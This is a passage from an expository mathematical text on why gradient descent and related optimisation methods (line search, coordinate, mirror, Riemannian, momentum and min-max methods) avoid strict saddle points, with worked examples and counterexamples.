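Their local proof uses the Lyapunov–Perron method, which solves for a whole trajectory at once instead of constructing a surface and improving it. Near the saddle, each step is a linear map plus a small remainder. Unrolling the steps expresses every iterate in terms of the starting point and the earlier remainders. This gives an equation whose unknown is the whole sequence of iterates. On a suitable space of sequences that converge to the saddle, the equation has exactly one solution for each choice of the starting point's stable part. The starting point's unstable part is therefore a function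 of its stable part, and the graph of that function is the required surface.

The paper claimed the result for all strict saddles, isolated or not. Muşat and Boumal report that the three have since confirmed that their proof does not cover non-isolated saddles. The local theorem states that any trajectory that stays near the saddle lies on a surface whose points all converge to that saddle. This fails on a line of saddles, because a run that starts at a neighbouring saddle stays there instead of converging to the first. The proof also needs all the step sizes to be small enough for every g_k to be a diffeomorphism.

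### A sequence of graphs

In 2026, Muşat and Boumal removed both restrictions with a new local theorem, the center-stable set theorem. It replaces the single invariant graph with the graphs of a sequence of functions φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, …, where g_k sends the graph of φ_k into the graph of φ_{k+1}. A trajectory that stays near the saddle moves from each graph to the next.

For an example, take f(x, y) = x²/2 − y²/2 + x²y again, whose saddle is the origin. Near the origin the graphs are approximately parabolas y = a_k x², and comparing coefficients as before gives

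(1 + α_k)a_k − α_k = a_{k+1}(1 − α_k)².

With a constant step size of 0.5, every a_k is 0.4. With α_k = 0.5/(k + 1), the coefficients start at about 0.393, 0.356 and 0.347 and tend to 1/3. Because the coefficients differ, a point on the first parabola is slightly off the second, but one step moves it onto the second.

The theorem assumes that every g_k is pseudo-hyperbolic in the earlier sense, but the stretching bounds λ_k and μ_k and the remainder bound ε_k may now depend on k. The additional requirement is a non-summability condition:

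Σ ε_k/(μ_k − 2ε_k) = ∞.

For gradient descent with step sizes α_k that tend to 0, we can take λ_k = 1, μ_k = 1 + cα_k and ε_k = cα_k/5, where −c is the negative Hessian eigenvalue closest to zero. The theorem can use the same ball for every k because the remainder of g_k is α_k times a fixed function, so it shrinks at the same rate as the gap between μ_k and λ_k. The condition then holds exactly when the sum of the step sizes diverges. This allows slightly faster decay than 1/k, for example α_k = 1/(k log k) for k ≥ 2.

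How do we find the graphs? Let Γ_k be the graph transform for g_k, which turns a graph into the set of points that g_k sends onto it. We need φ_k = Γ_kφ_{k+1} for every k. We cannot use this equation as a recursion, because each function depends on the next one and there is no last one to start from. Muşat and Boumal start from the flat graph, the zero function, at a late time m + 1 and work backwards to time k. The result is

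φ_{k,m} = Γ_k Γ_{k+1} ⋯ Γ_m(0),

whose graph consists of the points that are on the flat center-stable subspace at time m + 1 if they start at time k. The function φ_k is the limit as m tends to infinity.

This limit exists because of the non-summability condition. Each Γ_i is a contraction with factor at most (λ_i + ε_i)/(μ_i − 2ε_i). Replacing the flat graph at the late time with any other candidate changes the graph at time k by at most the product of these factors from k to m. Each factor is below 1 by at least ε_i/(μ_i − 2ε_i). These amounts have an infinite sum, so the product tends to zero and the choice of final graph does not affect the limit.

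The same condition forces trajectories that stay near the saddle onto the graphs. Each step multiplies the deviation from the relevant graph by at least μ_i − 2ε_i, which exceeds 1 + 2ε_i. If x_k deviates by d from the graph of φ_{k,m}, the trajectory's distance from the flat subspace at time m + 1 is therefore at least d times the product of these factors from k to m. Non-summability makes the product tend to infinity as m grows, so for a bounded trajectory d must tend to zero, and x_k lies on the graph of φ_k.

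With c = 1 and α_k = 1/(k + 1), the growth factors are 1 + 0.6/(k + 1), so their product, the guaranteed growth, is proportional to k^0.6. The product of the contraction factors is proportional to k^(−0.4). Both rates are exponential for a constant step size, but the argument only requires the growth product to diverge and the contraction product to go to zero.

Every φ_k has slope at most 1, so its graph has measure zero, and so does the union of all the graphs. Muşat and Boumal call this union a center-stable set rather than a manifold because they do not know whether the graphs are smooth. The set accounts for every trajectory that stays near the saddle, whatever its limit, so the usual countable cover handles non-isolated saddles. They leave open whether a similar set exists under a weaker non-summability condition, or without any such condition.

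### Why the maps must agree on directions

The theorem also requires a common splitting. All the maps must have the same center-stable subspace and the same unstable subspace at the saddle. Without this requirement, a sequence of maps can send every point to the origin even though each map on its own expands some direction. Muşat and Boumal give the linear maps

g₁(x, y) = (0, −x/5 + 2y) and g₂(x, y) = (198x + y/5, 2y).

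The map g₁ has eigenvalues 0 and 2. It doubles points on the y-axis and sends the line through the origin and (10, 1) to the origin. The map g₂ has eigenvalues 198 and 2, so it has no shrinking direction. Suppose each round applies g₂ twice and then g₁. After the first round, every point is on the y-axis, since g₁ sends the whole plane there. In the second round, two applications of g₂ take (0, 1) to (0.2, 2) and then to (40, 4), which is a multiple of (10, 1), so g₁ sends it to the origin. By linearity, the same happens to every other point on the y-axis. Every starting point therefore reaches the origin within two rounds, which means the matrix g₁g₂g₂ is nilpotent, with square zero.

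Here g₁ collapses the plane onto a line, so it lacks the Luzin N⁻¹ property, but invertible maps can produce the same result. The invertible maps (2x, y/4) and (x/4, 2y) have the same eigenvectors and differ only in which direction is unstable. Each doubles one coordinate, but if we alternate between them, both coordinates halve every two steps, so every starting point converges to the origin.

Gradient descent largely avoids the problem, because the derivative of each g_k at the saddle, I − α_k∇²f(x*), has the same eigenvectors as the Hessian. Directions with negative curvature expand at every step size. A direction with positive curvature h expands only when α_k is above 2/h, so it can switch between center-stable and unstable during a run. For instance, if h = 10 and the step size alternates between 0.1 and 0.3, the factor 1 − α_kh alternates between 0 and −2. The theorem does not cover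 such a schedule. If the step sizes tend to zero, every direction of positive curvature is center-stable from some step on.

### Polynomial and cosine schedules

The global half of the proof works as before, except that the composition of the maps g₀, …, g_{k−1} replaces k applications of one map. Each of the k maps must have the Luzin N⁻¹ property.

The resulting theorem assumes only that f has continuous second derivatives. Muşat and Boumal state it for three schedules:

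- constant: α_k = α₀;
- polynomial decay: α_k = α₀/(k + 1)^γ, with 0 < γ ≤ 1;
- cosine decay: for k ≥ 1, α_k = α₀/(k + 1)^γ · (1 + cos(π(k + ½)/(2T + 1))), with 0 < γ ≤ 1 and a whole number T ≥ 0.

For fixed γ and T and almost every α₀ > 0, gradient descent with any of these schedules avoids the strict saddles of f. As with a constant step size, α₀ may be arbitrarily large. In the cosine schedule, the step size repeatedly falls and rises. The ½ ensures that the cosine is never −1, so the step size is never zero.

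Almost every α₀ works because α_k = c_k α₀ for fixed constants c_k > 0. The step sizes whose maps lack the Luzin N⁻¹ property form a null set N, so α₀ is bad only if it lies in N/c_k for some k. Each N/c_k is null, and there are countably many of them, so the bad values of α₀ form a null set.

Some exceptions do occur. The smooth function from the previous section equals ½‖x‖² beyond distance 2 from its saddle at the origin. Under the schedule α₀/(k + 1) with α₀ = 2, the first step sends every x beyond that distance to −x, and the second step, of size 1, sends −x to the saddle. The same starting points reach the saddle for every positive whole number α₀, because one of the step sizes α₀, α₀/2, α₀/3, … equals 1. Until that step, the iterates are never closer to the origin than they started, so they stay where the function equals ½‖x‖², and the step of size 1 takes them to the saddle.

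The factor (k + 1)^γ in the cosine schedule makes the steps tend to zero, which is enough to classify the directions. Cosine schedules in machine learning often lack this factor. If the gradient is L-Lipschitz, a simpler condition covers them, namely that the steps stay below some fixed number less than 1/L and their sum is infinite. All the maps are then diffeomorphisms, and the result holds for every such schedule. Repeated cosine cycles of equal height satisfy this condition if their largest step is below 1/L.

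### Backtracking line search

A schedule applies the same maps to every starting point. In a line search, the step size depends on the current iterate and so on the starting point. The standard method is Armijo backtracking. It has three parameters: a first candidate ᾱ > 0, a shrinking factor τ and a tolerance r, both between 0 and 1. At each iterate x, it tries the step sizes ᾱ, τᾱ, τ²ᾱ, … and takes the first that satisfies

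f(x) − f(x − α∇f(x)) ≥ rα‖∇f(x)‖².

So f has to fall by at least a fraction r of the decrease predicted from the slope at x. The method does not require the value of L, and it adapts to the local curvature.

The accepted step size can jump when the current point changes slightly, which makes the iteration map discontinuous. Take f(x, y) = (x² − y²)/2 with ᾱ = 1.5, τ = 0.5 and r = 0.5. The condition accepts 1.5 if |y| is at least |x|/√5, and otherwise the method uses 0.75. The boundary between these cases consists of two lines through the saddle, so the jumps occur arbitrarily close to it. Near (1, 0.447), which is on the boundary, the next iterate is close to (−0.5, 1.12) on one side and close to (0.25, 0.78) on the other. The center-stable manifold theorem does not apply because it requires a continuously differentiable map near the saddle.

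In this example the method still avoids the saddle, since every step multiplies y by at least 1.75. For a general function, we could treat each infinite sequence of accepted step sizes as a schedule. But even if the starting points that lead to a saddle under each schedule formed a null set, the union of these sets could have positive volume, because two possible step sizes are enough to produce uncountably many schedules.

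### A line search that settles

Musat and Boumal solved this problem in 2025 by changing where the standard method starts each search. They choose a threshold ε > 0. If the gradient at the new iterate has length at least ε, the next search starts from ᾱ as usual. Otherwise, it starts from the step size just used. Near a critical point, the step size therefore cannot grow until the gradient's length reaches ε again.

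For the function above, suppose ε = 0.5 and the run starts at (0.1, 0.001). The standard method takes two steps of size 0.75 and then switches to 1.5, and the gradient exceeds 0.5 after 8 steps. The modified method stays at 0.75 and takes 12 steps to pass 0.5.

The step size eventually becomes constant whenever a run converges to a critical point. The gradient tends to zero along such a run, so its norm eventually stays below ε, and from then on the step size cannot increase. Near the limit, the gradient has some Lipschitz constant L′, and every candidate step size up to 2(1 − r)/L′ passes the test. The search therefore never reduces the step size below 2τ(1 − r)/L′, unless it was already smaller. All candidates have the form τⁱᾱ, so only finitely many lie above any positive bound. Since the step size no longer increases and can take only finitely many values, it must become constant.

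From then on, the run is ordinary gradient descent with step size τⁱᾱ for some i. If the limit is a strict saddle, the current iterate lies in a null set Wᵢ by the constant-step theorem. We do not know i in advance, so we take the union Z₀ of all the Wᵢ, which is still null. We also do not know which map the method used in the previous step, but there are only countably many possibilities, so we take the preimages of Z₀ under all of them. Their union Z₁ is null if every map has the Luzin N⁻¹ property. Repeating this gives null sets Z₂, Z₃ and so on, and the starting point lies in some Zₖ. The argument works even though the step size is chosen discontinuously, because the proof includes every choice the method could have made.

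The theorem holds for every function with continuous second derivatives, for all τ, r and ε, and for almost every ᾱ, but not all. On the smooth function that equals ½‖x‖² beyond distance 2, ᾱ = 1 fails just as the constant step size 1 does. The step to the saddle reduces f by exactly half of what the slope predicts, so the line search accepts it whenever r is at most ½.

### Other backtracking rules

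Truong (2019), in *Convergence to minima for the continuous version of Backtracking Gradient Descent*, replaced the discontinuous step size with a smooth function h(x). The iteration map is then x − h(x)∇f(x). At a critical point x*, the gradient is zero, so the variation of h does not affect the map's derivative, which is I − h(x*)∇²f(x*). Strict saddles are therefore still unstable fixed points of a single map. Truong proved that one can always choose h so that every step satisfies Armijo's condition and the map avoids strict saddles. The result requires only that the gradient be locally Lipschitz and that f be twice continuously differentiable near its strict saddles. But the proof builds h by gluing together step sizes from many small regions, which does not give a practical formula.

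Truong's discrete variant, Backtracking GD-New, uses a bound L(x) on how fast the gradient changes within some distance ρ(x) of x, where L and ρ are continuous functions. It takes the largest candidate step size δ with δ < a/L(x) and δ‖∇f(x)‖ < ρ(x), where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Near a saddle the gradient is small, so only the first condition matters. Since L is continuous, the method selects the same candidate throughout some neighbourhood of the saddle x*, unless a/L(x*) equals one of the candidates. Choosing the parameters at random almost surely prevents this at every isolated saddle. But along a curve of saddles L(x) may vary, and a/L(x) may cross a candidate value whatever the parameters are. For non-isolated saddles, Truong needs further assumptions, including an upper bound on L(x) over all of them.

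Musat and Boumal object that a line search Truong proposed in 2025 is hard to implement because it needs an explicit estimate of the local Lipschitz constant L(x) at every step. Their own rule, like the standard one, only compares values of f.

Truong conjectured in a 2019 paper that, for the standard Armijo rule, the starting points whose iterates come arbitrarily close to a strict saddle infinitely often form a null set. This is stronger than avoidance because it also covers runs that do not converge. *Backtracking New Q-Newton's method* (2022) called even avoidance an open question, and the September 2026 revision of Musat and Boumal's paper still lists it as open. No proof is known, although the standard rule differs from their modified version only where the gradient is shorter than ε, and ε can be arbitrarily small.

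## Coordinate, proximal, mirror, Riemannian and momentum methods

The proof that gradient descent avoids strict saddles uses only a few facts about the gradient step. In 2017, Lee and colleagues isolated these facts and checked them for several other minimisation methods. Similar arguments cover methods with momentum and some learning rules in games.

### The recipe

To prove that a method avoids strict saddles, it is enough to do three things:

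1. Write the method as repeated use of one continuously differentiable map g.
2. Show that every strict saddle is an unstable fixed point of g.
3. Show that the preimage under g of every null set is null.

The rest of the proof is the same as for gradient descent. For the third step, Lee and colleagues showed in each case that Dg(x) is invertible at every x, while Musat and Boumal need invertibility only at almost every x. Unlike the second step, which concerns only the saddles, the third concerns the whole space, and it usually limits the step size.

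### The proximal point algorithm

The proximal point algorithm, which served earlier to undo a gradient step, moves from x to the point z that minimises f(z) + ‖z − x‖²/(2α). The new point g(x) therefore satisfies

g(x) = x − α∇f(g(x)).

Differentiating this equation gives

Dg(x) = (I + α∇²f(g(x)))⁻¹.

If ∇f is L-Lipschitz and α is below 1/L, the expression to be minimised is strongly convex, so g(x) exists and is unique. The eigenvalues of I + α∇²f are then all positive, so Dg(x) is invertible everywhere. At a strict saddle, a negative Hessian eigenvalue λ gives Dg the eigenvalue 1/(1 + αλ), which is greater than 1. For λ = −1 and α = 0.5, this eigenvalue is 2, compared with 1.5 for gradient descent.

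With larger steps the method may be undefined. For example, when f(x) = −x²/2 and α > 1, the expression to be minimised has no minimum.

### Coordinate descent

Coordinate descent updates one variable at a time, replacing xᵢ by xᵢ − α ∂f/∂xᵢ and using the latest values of the other variables. Let g be a full cycle through all n variables in a fixed order. By the chain rule, Dg(x) is a product of n matrices, one for each update:

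Dg(x) = (I − αeₙeₙᵀ∇²f(yₙ)) ⋯ (I − αe₁e₁ᵀ∇²f(y₁)),

where eᵢ is the i-th coordinate vector and yᵢ is the point just before the i-th update. The i-th factor differs from the identity only in row i, and its determinant is 1 − α ∂²f/∂xᵢ². So Dg(x) is invertible everywhere if α is below 1/L_max, where L_max bounds the size of the second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ². This can allow much larger steps than 1/L. For ½(x₁ + … + xₙ)², for example, L is n but L_max is 1.

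The instability of the saddles is harder to prove than for gradient descent. The factors are not symmetric, and we cannot read off the eigenvalues of a product from those of its factors. Take f(x, y) = xy, which has a strict saddle at the origin. The two updates have the matrices

(1, −α; 0, 1) and (1, 0; −α, 1),

with rows separated by semicolons. Both have 1 as their only eigenvalue. But their product has determinant 1 and trace 2 + α², so one of its eigenvalues is above 1. With α = 1, the run from (1, −1) goes to (2, −3), (5, −8) and (13, −21). The entries are Fibonacci numbers, and each cycle multiplies them by about 2.62 in the long run.

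For the general case, let H be the Hessian at the saddle and J = Dg(x*). Lee and colleagues start from an eigenvector of H with a negative eigenvalue, apply J repeatedly and follow the quantity q(z) = zᵀHz, which is negative at the start. The update of coordinate i changes z to z − α(eᵢᵀHz)eᵢ, and so

q(new z) = q(z) − α(eᵢᵀHz)²(2 − αHᵢᵢ) ≤ q(z) − α(eᵢᵀHz)².

The inequality holds because αHᵢᵢ is below 1. So q never increases, but we also need it to fall at a definite rate. We can ignore any component of z in the null space of H, since it affects neither q nor the updates. Then ‖Hz‖ is at least a fixed multiple of ‖z‖. If every update in a cycle were tiny compared with ‖z‖, z would hardly move during the cycle and every entry of Hz would have to be tiny too, which contradicts this bound. So at least one update per cycle reduces q by at least a fixed multiple of ‖z‖². Since ‖z‖² is at least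 |q(z)|/L, each cycle multiplies |q| by at least 1 + ε for some fixed ε > 0.

Since |q(z)| is at most L‖z‖² when q is negative, ‖z‖ must also grow exponentially, at least like (1 + ε)^(t/2) after t cycles. By Gelfand's formula, the largest eigenvalue magnitude of J is the limit of ‖Jᵗ‖^(1/t) as t tends to infinity. It is therefore at least √(1 + ε), so the saddle is an unstable fixed point.

The same proof works for block coordinate descent, which updates a group of variables at once. The step size must be below 1/L_b, where L_b bounds the norms of the corresponding diagonal blocks of the Hessian. If the method chooses coordinates at random, the argument has to change because there is no longer a single map g. Musat and Boumal note that Li and colleagues used similar ideas in 2019 for alternating minimisation, which minimises fully over one block of variables and then over the other.

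### Mirror descent and learning in games

Mirror descent suits problems whose variables must stay in a restricted region, such as probabilities, which have to be positive. It uses a strictly convex function Φ on the region, the mirror map, and applies the gradient step to ∇Φ(x) instead of x:

∇Φ(x_{k+1}) = ∇Φ(x_k) − α∇f(x_k).

With Φ(x) = ½‖x‖² this is ordinary gradient descent. Lee and colleagues assume that Φ has continuous second derivatives and that ∇Φ takes every possible value. Its length must also tend to infinity at the boundary, with −∇Φ pointing inwards there. These conditions ensure that a next point exists and lies inside the region. Differentiating the update gives

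Dg(x) = ∇²Φ(g(x))⁻¹(∇²Φ(x) − α∇²f(x)).

If all eigenvalues of ∇²Φ are at least m > 0 and those of ∇²f are at most L, the matrix in brackets is positive definite for α below m/L, so Dg(x) is invertible.

At a critical point x*, Dg is I − αA⁻¹H, with A = ∇²Φ(x*) and H = ∇²f(x*). The matrix A⁻¹H is usually not symmetric, but it has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix S = A^(−1/2)HA^(−1/2). If H has a negative eigenvalue, then vᵀHv < 0 for some vector v. Setting w = A^(1/2)v gives wᵀSw = vᵀHv < 0, so S also has a negative eigenvalue. The mirror map affects how fast the iterates leave a strict saddle, but it can't make the saddle stable.

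The best-known example is the multiplicative weights method. Its region is the set of vectors with positive entries that sum to 1, and its mirror map is Σxᵢ log xᵢ. Each step multiplies xᵢ by exp(−α ∂f/∂xᵢ) and then rescales the entries to sum to 1. Here m is at least 1, so any α below 1/L is allowed.

Let f = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the probabilities of two options. This is half the probability that two people choosing independently with these probabilities make different choices, so minimising f makes agreement more likely. The point (½, ½) is a maximum of f within the region. One step multiplies the ratio x₁/x₂ by exp(α(x₁ − x₂)), so the more probable option becomes more probable still. Near (½, ½), the deviation grows by a factor of 1 + α/2 per step. Every start except (½, ½) leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1), where both people make the same choice.

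These two limits lie on the boundary, which the theorem does not cover. Every vector with a single nonzero entry is a fixed point of multiplicative weights for any f, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied. Lee and colleagues point out that their result therefore does not rule out convergence to saddles on the boundary.

Game theorists used related arguments before the work on gradient descent. In 2009, Robert Kleinberg, Georgios Piliouras and Éva Tardos studied congestion games, in which each player chooses resources, such as roads, that get worse as more players use them. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium is pure if every player settles on one option and mixed if some randomise. Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos showed that in almost all congestion games, players who use multiplicative weights end up at pure equilibria, because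 the mixed ones are unstable.

A 2015 result by Ruta Mehta, Ioannis Panageas and Piliouras is closer to saddle avoidance. In coordination games, where all players receive the same payoff, a discrete form of multiplicative weights converges to a pure equilibrium from all but a measure-zero set of starting points, under mild conditions on the payoffs. Mixed equilibria may far outnumber pure ones, and there may even be uncountably many. The same equations describe the evolution of organisms with one copy of each gene, so the result implies that their genetic diversity disappears in the long run.

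### Gradient descent on curved spaces

Some problems restrict the variables to a curved surface or its higher-dimensional counterpart, a manifold. Riemannian gradient descent first takes the part of the gradient that is tangent to the manifold, written grad f(x). A retraction R then turns the tangent step v into a point R_x(v) on the manifold. It must agree with x + v to first order for small v. On the unit sphere, for example, one can add v to x and divide the result by its length. The iteration map is

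g(x) = R_x(−α grad f(x)).

At a critical point x*, the Riemannian gradient step has length zero, so only the first-order behaviour of the retraction R affects the derivative of the update map g. This derivative is Dg(x*) = I − α Hess f(x*), where α is the step size and Hess f is the Riemannian Hessian. Strict saddles are therefore unstable for every α > 0 and every retraction.

When A has eigenvalues 1, 2 and 3, the critical points of f(x) = ½xᵀAx on the unit sphere in three dimensions are the unit eigenvectors of A. A Riemannian gradient step of size α multiplies the coordinate for eigenvalue a by 1 + α(xᵀAx − a), then rescales x to unit length. Near the saddle, which is the eigenvector for a = 2, the factors with α = 0.2 are about 1.2 for a = 1, 1 for a = 2 and 0.8 for a = 3. The component for a = 1 grows relative to the others, so the run leaves the saddle unless that component is zero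 at the start. The starts that lead to a saddle lie on a great circle, which has zero area on the sphere.

Away from the critical points, whether preimages of null sets are null depends on the retraction. Lee and colleagues treated compact manifolds, with projection to the nearest point as the retraction. At α = 0, g is the identity and its determinant is 1. On a compact manifold, the determinant changes at a bounded rate as α increases, so it stays positive up to some threshold α > 0. This proves saddle avoidance for all step sizes below the threshold, but the threshold may be very small.

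In 2025, Musat and Boumal removed the step-size limit for almost every α, provided that the manifold and the retraction are real-analytic. The loss still needs only continuous second derivatives. For a fixed x, the determinant of Dg is real-analytic in α rather than polynomial, and it is nonzero at α = 0, so it vanishes only for a null set of step sizes. Fubini's theorem then gives the result as in flat space. The standard retractions on spheres and on sets of orthogonal matrices are real-analytic.

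Some condition on R is needed because the definition of a retraction constrains only short steps. In flat space with a saddle at the origin, we could use R_x(v) = q(‖v‖)(x + v), where q is smooth, equals 1 for small ‖v‖ and equals 0 for ‖v‖ above some d. Wherever the gradient is longer than d, every step with α ≥ 1 lands exactly on the saddle. Musat and Boumal construct their counterexample this way. They also object to a 2020 proof by Hou, Li and Zhang, which shows that g is invertible near critical points but does not rule out such a collapse elsewhere.

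For some manifolds, Musat and Boumal also give ranges in which every step size α works. On spheres with the rescaling retraction, any α below 1/L works. If the method instead moves along a great circle, their proof covers α up to 0.4/L. On complete, simply connected manifolds with nonpositive curvature, moving along a geodesic allows any α below 1/L.

### The heavy-ball method

Momentum methods use the previous step as well as the current gradient. The simplest is Polyak's heavy-ball method,

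x_{k+1} = x_k − α∇f(x_k) + β(x_k − x_{k−1}),

where β, usually between 0 and 1, is the share of the previous step that carries over. The next point depends on two earlier points, so there is no map from x_k to x_{k+1}. But there is one on pairs, as used by O'Neill and Wright (2017), in *Behavior of Accelerated Gradient Methods Near Critical Points of Nonconvex Functions*:

G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁ − α∇f(z₁) + β(z₁ − z₂), z₁).

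It sends (x_k, x_{k−1}) to (x_{k+1}, x_k). Its fixed points are the pairs (x*, x*) for which x* is a critical point of f.

In blocks, the derivative of G has the rows ((1 + β)I − α∇²f(z₁), −βI) and (I, 0), and its determinant is βⁿ. This does not depend on α or f, so the third step of the recipe holds for every step size if β is not zero. We can also write down the inverse:

G⁻¹(y₁, y₂) = (y₂, y₂ + (y₂ − y₁ − α∇f(y₂))/β).

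Two successive positions determine the one before them. Undoing a plain gradient step requires solving for the unknown earlier point, but here the pair already contains that point as y₂.

Momentum thus prevents the collapse seen in the smooth function that equals ½‖x‖² beyond distance 2 from its saddle at the origin. With α = 1 and x_{−1} = x₀, the first step from any x₀ beyond distance 2 still lands on the saddle, x₁ = 0, but the momentum term β(x₁ − x₀) then moves the iterate to x₂ = −βx₀.

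For the second step of the recipe, each Hessian eigenvalue λ at the saddle gives DG two eigenvalues, the roots of

μ² − (1 + β − αλ)μ + β = 0.

If λ is negative, the left-hand side is β at μ = 0 and αλ at μ = 1. For positive β it therefore has one root between 0 and 1 and another above 1, so the saddle is unstable. O'Neill and Wright restrict α and β further so that components along directions of positive curvature shrink. Avoiding saddles does not require this restriction, since additional unstable directions only reduce the dimension of the center-stable manifold.

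Momentum also speeds up the escape. With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and λ = −1, the roots are 1 ± √0.1, about 1.316 and 0.684, while gradient descent multiplies the deviation by 1.1 at each step. A deviation that starts with x_{−1} = x₀ grows a thousandfold in 27 steps with momentum and 73 without it. The advantage is larger for weak negative curvature. O'Neill and Wright analyse ½(x₁² − δx₂²) for small δ and find that the number of steps needed is proportional to 1/δ for gradient descent and 1/√δ for heavy ball with suitable parameters. For δ = 0.01, their choice of α = 3 and β = 0.97 gives thousandfold growth in 47 steps, compared with 695 for gradient descent with α = 1.

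### The usual start is a null set

For heavy ball, the starting pairs (x₀, x_{−1}) that lead to a strict saddle form a null set in the 2n-dimensional space of pairs. But people usually start the method with x_{−1} = x₀, so that there is no momentum at first. These pairs form an n-dimensional subspace, which is itself a null set, so the theorem doesn't rule out convergence to a strict saddle from every such start.

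O'Neill and Wright change the start slightly by drawing x₀ and another vector y at random and setting x_{−1} = x₀ + εy for a small ε. The starting pair then has a density in the space of pairs, and the probability of converging to a given strict saddle is zero. They say this change does not affect the method's practical performance.

For the usual start, they prove only a local result. If w is the displacement from the saddle, the pair (w, w) lies in the center-stable subspace only if w has no component along the directions of negative curvature. This is enough for a quadratic function, because its center-stable manifold is the subspace itself. For other functions, it leaves open what happens to starts farther from the saddle.

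Such starts can in fact fail. Let f(x, y) = x²/2 + h(y), where h is smooth with

h′(y) = −y for |y| ≤ 1 and h′(y) = √10·y for |y| ≥ 1.2.

The origin is a strict saddle. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9 again, let r = 1 − √0.1 ≈ 0.684 be the smaller root. If |y₀| is between 1.2 and 1.46 and y_{−1} = y₀, the first step gives y₁ = (1 − 0.1·√10)y₀ = ry₀, which lies between −1 and 1. The pair (y₁, y₀) is then on the shrinking eigenvector, so every later step also multiplies y by r. From y₀ = 1.3, the values are 0.889, 0.608, 0.416 and so on, tending to zero. The x-coordinate also tends to zero, so the method converges to the saddle from every point in two strips of the plane.

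This example satisfies the conditions of O'Neill and Wright's theorem, so their change to the initialization matters. But the example depends on an exact match between h, α and β, and any small change in x_{−1} pushes the pair off the shrinking direction. The step size is also above 1/L, because h″ has to reach about 24 between y = 1 and y = 1.2.

### Nesterov's method and continuous-time momentum

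Nesterov's accelerated method first extrapolates to y_k = x_k + β(x_k − x_{k−1}) and then takes a gradient step from there, x_{k+1} = y_k − α∇f(y_k). The determinant on pairs is now βⁿ det(I − α∇²f(y_k)), so the collapse that heavy ball escapes is possible again, and α below 1/L is once more a sufficient condition. The eigenvalues at a critical point solve

μ² − (1 + β)(1 − αλ)μ + β(1 − αλ) = 0.

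At μ = 1 the left-hand side is again αλ, so a negative λ always gives a root above 1. With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and λ = −1, this root is about 1.364, slightly larger than for heavy ball.

In practice β often changes from step to step, so the map changes too. These maps do not share their unstable directions, because the unstable eigenvector in the space of pairs is (v, v/μ), where v is an eigenvector of the Hessian and μ depends on β. The center-stable set theorem for changing step sizes requires a common unstable subspace, so it does not apply directly. According to Musat and Boumal, *Accelerated Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Optimization* (Dixit, Gürbüzbalaban and Bajwa, 2023) establishes strict saddle avoidance for Nesterov-type methods with varying momentum.

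In continuous time, the heavy-ball method becomes the equation of motion of a ball that rolls on the graph of f with friction. Apidopoulos, Mavrogeorgou and Tsironis (2025), in *Heavy-Ball Dynamics with Hessian-Driven Damping*, study a version with a second kind of friction:

x″ + ax′ + b∇²f(x)x′ + ∇f(x) = 0.

The term with b depends on the local curvature and reduces the oscillations that plain heavy ball tends to produce. At a critical point, each Hessian eigenvalue λ gives two growth rates s, the roots of s² + (a + bλ)s + λ = 0. Their product is λ, so if λ is negative, one root is positive and the saddle is unstable.

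The third step of the recipe is easier for a flow than for an algorithm. Following a smooth flow for one unit of time is a diffeomorphism because the flow can be reversed, so there is no step size to restrict. However, the equation contains the Hessian, which may be continuous but not differentiable, and the manifold theorem applies only to continuously differentiable systems. For b > 0, Apidopoulos and colleagues introduce a second variable y and use an equivalent system in x and y that contains the gradient but not the Hessian. This change of variables preserves null sets. For b = 0 it is unnecessary, because the equations for position and velocity already contain only the gradient.

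They also assume that f is bounded below and satisfies a Łojasiewicz condition, which near each critical point bounds the difference between f and its value at that point by a constant times a power of the gradient's length. The trajectories then converge, and the pairs of starting position and velocity that lead to a strict saddle form a null set, whether or not the saddles are isolated. Earlier results for this system required every critical point to have a nonsingular Hessian. As in discrete time, the theorem does not by itself cover a ball that starts at rest, because the pairs with zero velocity are also a null set.

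### Min–max problems

In a min–max problem, one player chooses x to make f(x, y) small, and another chooses y to make it large. A local solution is a point where x is a local minimum for fixed y and y is a local maximum for fixed x. Gradient descent–ascent updates both at once:

x ← x − α∂f/∂x, y ← y + α∂f/∂y.

If the gradient of f is L-Lipschitz and α is below 1/L, the derivative of this map is invertible everywhere, by the same estimate as for gradient descent. Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas proved in 2018 that the method therefore avoids its unstable fixed points. However, the stable fixed points no longer correspond to the solutions.

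For f = xy, the origin is a local solution because neither player can gain by moving alone. The derivative of the map has eigenvalues 1 ± iα, whose magnitude √(1 + α²) exceeds 1, so the solution is unstable and the iterates spiral outwards from every starting point except the origin.

The reverse can also happen. For f = x² + 2xy + y²/2 and α = 0.1, the eigenvalues at the origin have magnitude about 0.96, so gradient descent–ascent converges to the origin from every starting point. But when x = 0, f equals y²/2, so the maximising player has ended up at a minimum. The problem has no solution, because for any x this player can make f as large as they like.

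Daskalakis and Panageas also studied an optimistic variant, which replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. For f = xy and α = 0.1, this reduces the largest eigenvalue magnitude from about 1.005 to 0.995, which makes the solution stable. They showed that, for small steps and under mild assumptions, every local solution is stable for gradient descent–ascent, and every point that is stable for gradient descent–ascent is also stable for the optimistic variant. The example f = xy falls outside these assumptions because it has no curvature in x or y alone. The optimistic variant can therefore make solutions stable that are unstable for the plain method, but it also keeps all the plain method's stable points that are not solutions, including the origin of x² + 2xy + y²/2.

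## Methods with random steps

In the theorems so far, only the starting point x₀ is random, and a fixed rule determines every later iterate. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes every step random too because it estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the training data, a mini-batch. SGD with decreasing step sizes leaves a strict saddle from every starting point if noise remains there, but if the noise vanishes at the saddle, the saddle can attract almost every run.

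### Why the deterministic theorem does not carry over

One step of SGD is

x_{k+1} = x_k − α_k(∇f(x_k) + z_k),

where the error z_k averages to zero given everything that happened before. We could fix all the random choices in advance and treat the run as deterministic, with a different map at each step. But if the error does not vanish at a saddle, the saddle is not a fixed point of these maps, and the local theorem does not apply. If the error does vanish there, the maps may still disagree about which directions expand, and every run may then converge to the saddle, as in the earlier example of two alternating maps.

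A one-variable example shows what changes when the noise persists. Take f(y) = −y²/2 with step sizes 1/(k + 1), and let each z_k be 1 or −1 on the toss of a fair coin. Unrolling the steps gives

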